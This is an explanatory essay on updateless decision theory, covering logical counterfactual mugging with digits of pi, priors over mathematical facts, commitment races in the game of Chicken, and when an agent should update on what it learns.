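The commenter cousin_it doubted that UDT has trouble learning. He described two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other costing whoever opens it $10,000. A long computation would show which is which. A UDT agent does the computation and opens the envelope with the $100, or opens neither if it doesn't have time.

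Demski replied with an agent that is unsure of its own values. It gives even odds to the hypothesis that only puppies are valuable and the hypothesis that only rainbows are. Filling a world with puppies is worth 90 on the first hypothesis, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 on the second. The agent will see evidence of which hypothesis is true before it acts. Its policies have these expected values:

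| Policy | If each hypothesis values only what happens in its own world | If each also values what happens in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the agent acts on the evidence. In the last column, it makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters, because the rainbow hypothesis assigns value to rainbows in the puppy world too. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours".

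When cousin_it asked how a nosy hypothesis could make sense, Demski said that a utility function might assign value to mathematical facts, including facts about what other possible worlds contain. He agreed that many such hypotheses may be nonsense, but worried that a broad prior includes a lot of nonsense, which is hard to remove without learning.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Dai's agent keeps its prior over worlds fixed but handles logical uncertainty separately, which leaves open whether it should also keep its early beliefs about mathematics fixed. This question arises in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

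In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if the digit were even.

To decide whether to award the prize, Omega must work out what the agent would do if a mathematical fact were different. That supposition is impossible, and FDT has difficulty with suppositions of the same kind. For example, the next digit is 5, and an agent might compute the digit and pay only if it is odd. Running this agent's program unaltered outputs "pay", although the agent would refuse if it found the digit to be even. Nesov's Omega therefore replaces the result of the agent's computation with "even" and runs the rest of the program. The altered program outputs "refuse", so the agent gets no prize.

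Dai asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega used a fact as obvious as 0 being even. He argued that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, so the result must depend on how Omega's program works. An agent that knew Omega's program, and stood to gain enough, would rewrite itself to get the prize. Dai concluded that whatever algorithm an agent used, it would want to rewrite itself in at least one problem of this sort. Nesov thought a belief about 0 would be much harder to alter than one about a distant digit, because so much of an agent's other knowledge depends on it, but he saw no difference in principle.

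Dai also suggested a less paradoxical reason to pay. If the agent calculates "even", it can't tell whether the digit is even or Omega has altered the agent's code. The agent can pay because it is unsure about its code, without supposing that arithmetic might have been different.

### How much to compute first

An agent that has not computed the digit values paying at $4,950, as it would with a coin. Suppose it does some calculation before fixing its policy, and the result suggests that the digit is even:

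| What the agent has done | Weight left on an odd digit | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $4,950 |
| A fairly reliable calculation | 2% | $102 |
| A more reliable calculation | 0.5% | −$49.50 |
| A proof | 0 | −$100 |

The agent refuses to pay once its weight on an odd digit falls below 1/101. As it computes more, it is left with fewer worlds in which a different version of it could benefit from its payment.

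*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that an agent should preserve its early ignorance. Suppose an AI that can't yet compute the digit must write a successor that can. Omega will approach the successor, but the AI will receive the winnings. Having the successor pay amounts to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI writes a successor that pays. The successor must pay even though it will find the answer as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that never needs to bind its successors would therefore have to keep caring about impossible worlds.

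Nesov replied that mathematical discoveries differ from other observations. A UDT agent that sees heads learns where it is within a fixed collection of worlds, while an agent that sees a proof learns something about the collection itself. The agent may then value its whole strategy differently, even though it could have foreseen that change. Nesov didn't know how to balance the earlier valuation against the later one, but in this case he leaned towards refusing.

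No real agent can work out all of mathematics before choosing a policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that an agent that is part of its environment has to rely on models that fit inside that environment. This makes choosing a policy harder for mathematics than for coin tosses. An agent can list both results of a toss and assign an act to each, but it can't list everything it might one day prove. It therefore has to choose a program for its later, better-informed self to run.

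*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an algorithm for choosing such a program. Its prior covers mathematical theories that may be inconsistent. For example, one theory might add to ordinary arithmetic the claim that the billionth digit of pi is even, and another might add the claim that it is odd. One of them contains a contradiction, but finding it may require a long proof. The algorithm randomly samples proofs within each theory to estimate how much utility each candidate program would produce.

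A program that pays Omega scores well because it wins the prize under one of the theories. If someone instead offers a plain bet on the digit, the best program computes the digit before betting, because doing so wins under both theories. The agent can therefore use a mathematical fact in one situation and ignore it in another.

This works only if the prior is uncertain about the digit, and some natural priors aren't. Many theorists favour a prior that gives more weight to worlds that a shorter program can describe. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that such a prior already contains the digits of pi, because a short program prints them all. A program that changes one digit at an arbitrary place among the first million must also specify the place, which takes about 20 bits, and each bit halves the weight. The world with the changed digit therefore has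 only about a millionth of the weight of the unchanged one, so a $10,000 prize there is worth about a cent, and the agent refuses to pay.

Demski took a more direct approach in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). He used a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the better probabilities that come later. Demski suggested that an agent with n steps available might choose its policy after log(n) steps, or about 20 steps out of a million with a base-2 logarithm.

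Demski did not expect this method to give the insight that a real solution would. If the agent stops too early, its probabilities are chaotic, and if it stops too late, it already knows facts that it should have ignored. In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo proposed using an even earlier stage to decide how to choose the policy. Demski preferred to look for a method that fits people's intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore.

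### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on this problem, doubts that any stopping point is right for every agent. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes a trade-off. If an agent lets its choices depend on a digit of pi, it can use the digit wherever it is useful, but it stops coordinating with the version of itself that would have found a different digit. The agent faces the same trade-off for every fact it might learn.

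Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It learns by reacting to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so news can't lead it to act against its other possible selves. Soto agreed and said his description of such agents as afraid to learn was only a caricature. The trade-off is about which acts should depend on which information. The agent must decide this using its prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

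The trade-off disappears for an agent that foresees every use of a fact. Suppose the digit matters only if a quiz host asks for it or Omega offers the game. The best policy is to compute the digit for the host and ignore it for Omega. But an agent usually can't list the situations it will face or foresee how it will use a fact. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't help, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned. Yudkowsky is right that a good policy makes ignorance unnecessary, but an agent still needs a good enough prior to find such a policy.

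One commenter proposed that agents update on what they compute but not on what they observe. Such an agent pays when Omega tosses a coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit that the agent can compute. It never has a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter considered games that use digits too rare to worry about. Soto answered that philosophers have found no sharp line between computed and observed information. He also thought situations with the same structure might be common in bargaining, where some agents could gain by committing before they had thought much.

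### Races to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Suppose each can commit to driving straight, or wait to see what the other has done. If both wait, they both swerve. The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Other commits | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | −40, −40 | 10, 0 |
| Agent waits | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

If an agent assigns probability h to the other agent waiting, its expected payoff is 10h − 40(1 − h) from committing and 5h from waiting, so it commits if h is above 8/9. If two agents both start with h at 0.95 and each treats the other's choice as independent of its own, each expects 7.5 from committing and 4.75 from waiting, so both commit and they crash.

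With more thought, each agent might have realized that the other was about to commit. But an agent that expects to back down once it learns this has a reason to commit before it finds out. Soto points out that an agent can learn about the other's move without seeing it, because thinking about the other's incentives provides some information. An agent that updates and then makes its best response never crashes into a committed driver, but a rival who knows this can commit and take the payoff of 10.

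Exact copies that know they are copies don't have this problem. If they all commit, each gets −40, and if they all wait, each gets 5, so a UDT agent waits. The problem arises between agents that don't know how closely their choices are linked, or that have different priors.

Some commenters questioned whether updateless agents could race to decide first, since each agent's program already determines what it will do. Soto answered that neither agent knows what it will do until it has finished deliberating. An agent that believes driving straight makes the other more likely to swerve may fix its choice early, before it has thought as much as it could.

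Another commenter suggested that an agent facing a committed driver should sometimes drive straight anyway. With these payoffs, if the agent does so with probability p, the committed driver's expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 40p. This falls below the 5 from mutual waiting when p exceeds 0.1, so a rival that can predict this response does better to wait. With p just above 0.1, the agent loses about 4 on average each time it meets a driver who has committed regardless. Soto accepted that such policies might often work, but noted that agents may disagree about which outcomes are fair and punish one another's attempts to enforce them.

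### Updating after a delay

Demski doubts that an agent should ignore the same fact forever. He imagines that Omega returns every week and always relies on the original coin toss. If the coin landed heads, Omega asks for $100 each week. If it had landed tails, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted the agent would pay. The calculation is the same each week, so a UDT agent never stops paying. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they have lost $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed. Dai, however, saw nothing wrong with continuing to pay.

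Let P₀ be an agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the result of conditionalising it on the first n pieces of information the agent receives. Demski defines two conditions:

- **Learning-UDT.** For every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are those that UDT recommends with Pₙ as its prior.
- **Eventual Learning.** At any time, the agent follows UDT with some Pₙ as its prior, and n grows without limit as time passes.

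Learning-UDT requires the agent's original prior and all its later ones to eventually recommend the same acts. No agent can meet this condition in the weekly game, because P₀ recommends paying forever and any prior that includes the result of the toss recommends refusing. A UDT agent could meet it only if its prior limited how long one world's payoffs can depend on what the agent does in another. Demski left open whether one can construct such a prior that is also broad enough for the agent to learn about games like Omega's.

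Eventual Learning allows the recommendations to change. Suppose an agent updates on every fact a year after learning it. In the weekly game it pays 52 times, losing $5,200, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent pays every time, because it has not yet updated on the latest toss. Lizard World also loses its influence once the agent has updated on enough evidence. However, the agent abandons some policies that its original prior favours. By that prior, each further week of payment in the original game would have been worth another $4,950.

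Demski raises the objection that this agent will want to modify itself so that it never updates, just as a causal agent wants to bind itself before meeting Omega. He replies that nobody has proved that UDT agents would leave themselves unmodified either. An agent with a broad prior might well modify itself badly out of ignorance. He offers Eventual Learning to show what UDT lacks, not as a settled requirement of rationality.

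Demski also considers treating heads and tails as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will visit five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails. Never paying gives 500 × 500 = 250,000. Paying twice gives 300 × 20,500 = 6.15 million, slightly more than the 6.10 million from paying three times, and paying every time gives zero. The agent therefore pays twice and then refuses. However, the calculation assumes that each party would have nothing without an agreement. On heads the agent would keep its $500, so it has no reason to bargain unless it gains something elsewhere.

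### How much to know before committing

Any version of UDT must specify how old a prior to use. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* considers the most extreme choice, a prior from before the agent existed. One reason to go back that far is that other agents may have reasoned about the agent's code when deciding whether to create it. But such a prior includes only what pure reason can establish about the universe, so any fault in it could do great damage. According to the essay, updating agents with reasonable priors should eventually agree, and updatelessness removes this safeguard.

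A prior from shortly after the agent's creation would be less dangerous, since the agent would know some basic facts by then. But retroactive commitment from that point matters mainly for agents with limited computation, which are also the ones most likely to have been wrong about mathematics. If they also keep their early mathematical beliefs, a single mistake could commit them to a stupid strategy forever.

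The essay suggests that an agent instead use EDT and everything it now knows to choose a policy for the future. It would prepare for the predictors it expects to meet, but it would have no reason to honour a bargain whose result it already knew. This is not entirely safe either, because an agent that could rewrite itself from the start might adopt a permanent policy while it still knew almost nothing.

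A sequel, *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, considers the question from the designers' side. Designers already know a good deal about which universe they live in. A UDT agent with a broad prior would sacrifice some of their interests to benefit universes they know are not theirs, which the author compares to paying a tax. The post recommends that an agent update at least until it knows what its designers know. The designers could prevent it from modifying itself before then, or give it a prior that makes it cautious about doing so. A person who wants to adopt UDT should likewise start from her recent beliefs.

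This advice fits the engineer who, before the toss, would build an agent that pays Omega, but who has no reason to build one after seeing heads. It assumes that she cares only about the actual universe. Someone who also cares about other possible worlds may not consider the payments a waste.

Designers may also be unsure which prior is their own. Demski imagines that they have narrowed it down to two candidates and that an AI could find out which is right. If acting on an even mixture of the two would lead to disaster, they would want the AI to update on what it found. Soto objects that even this update could be harmful, since another agent might exploit or punish it. He thinks no formal rule can identify in advance every fact that is safe to learn, so researchers should study which kinds of information are usually safe in the actual world.
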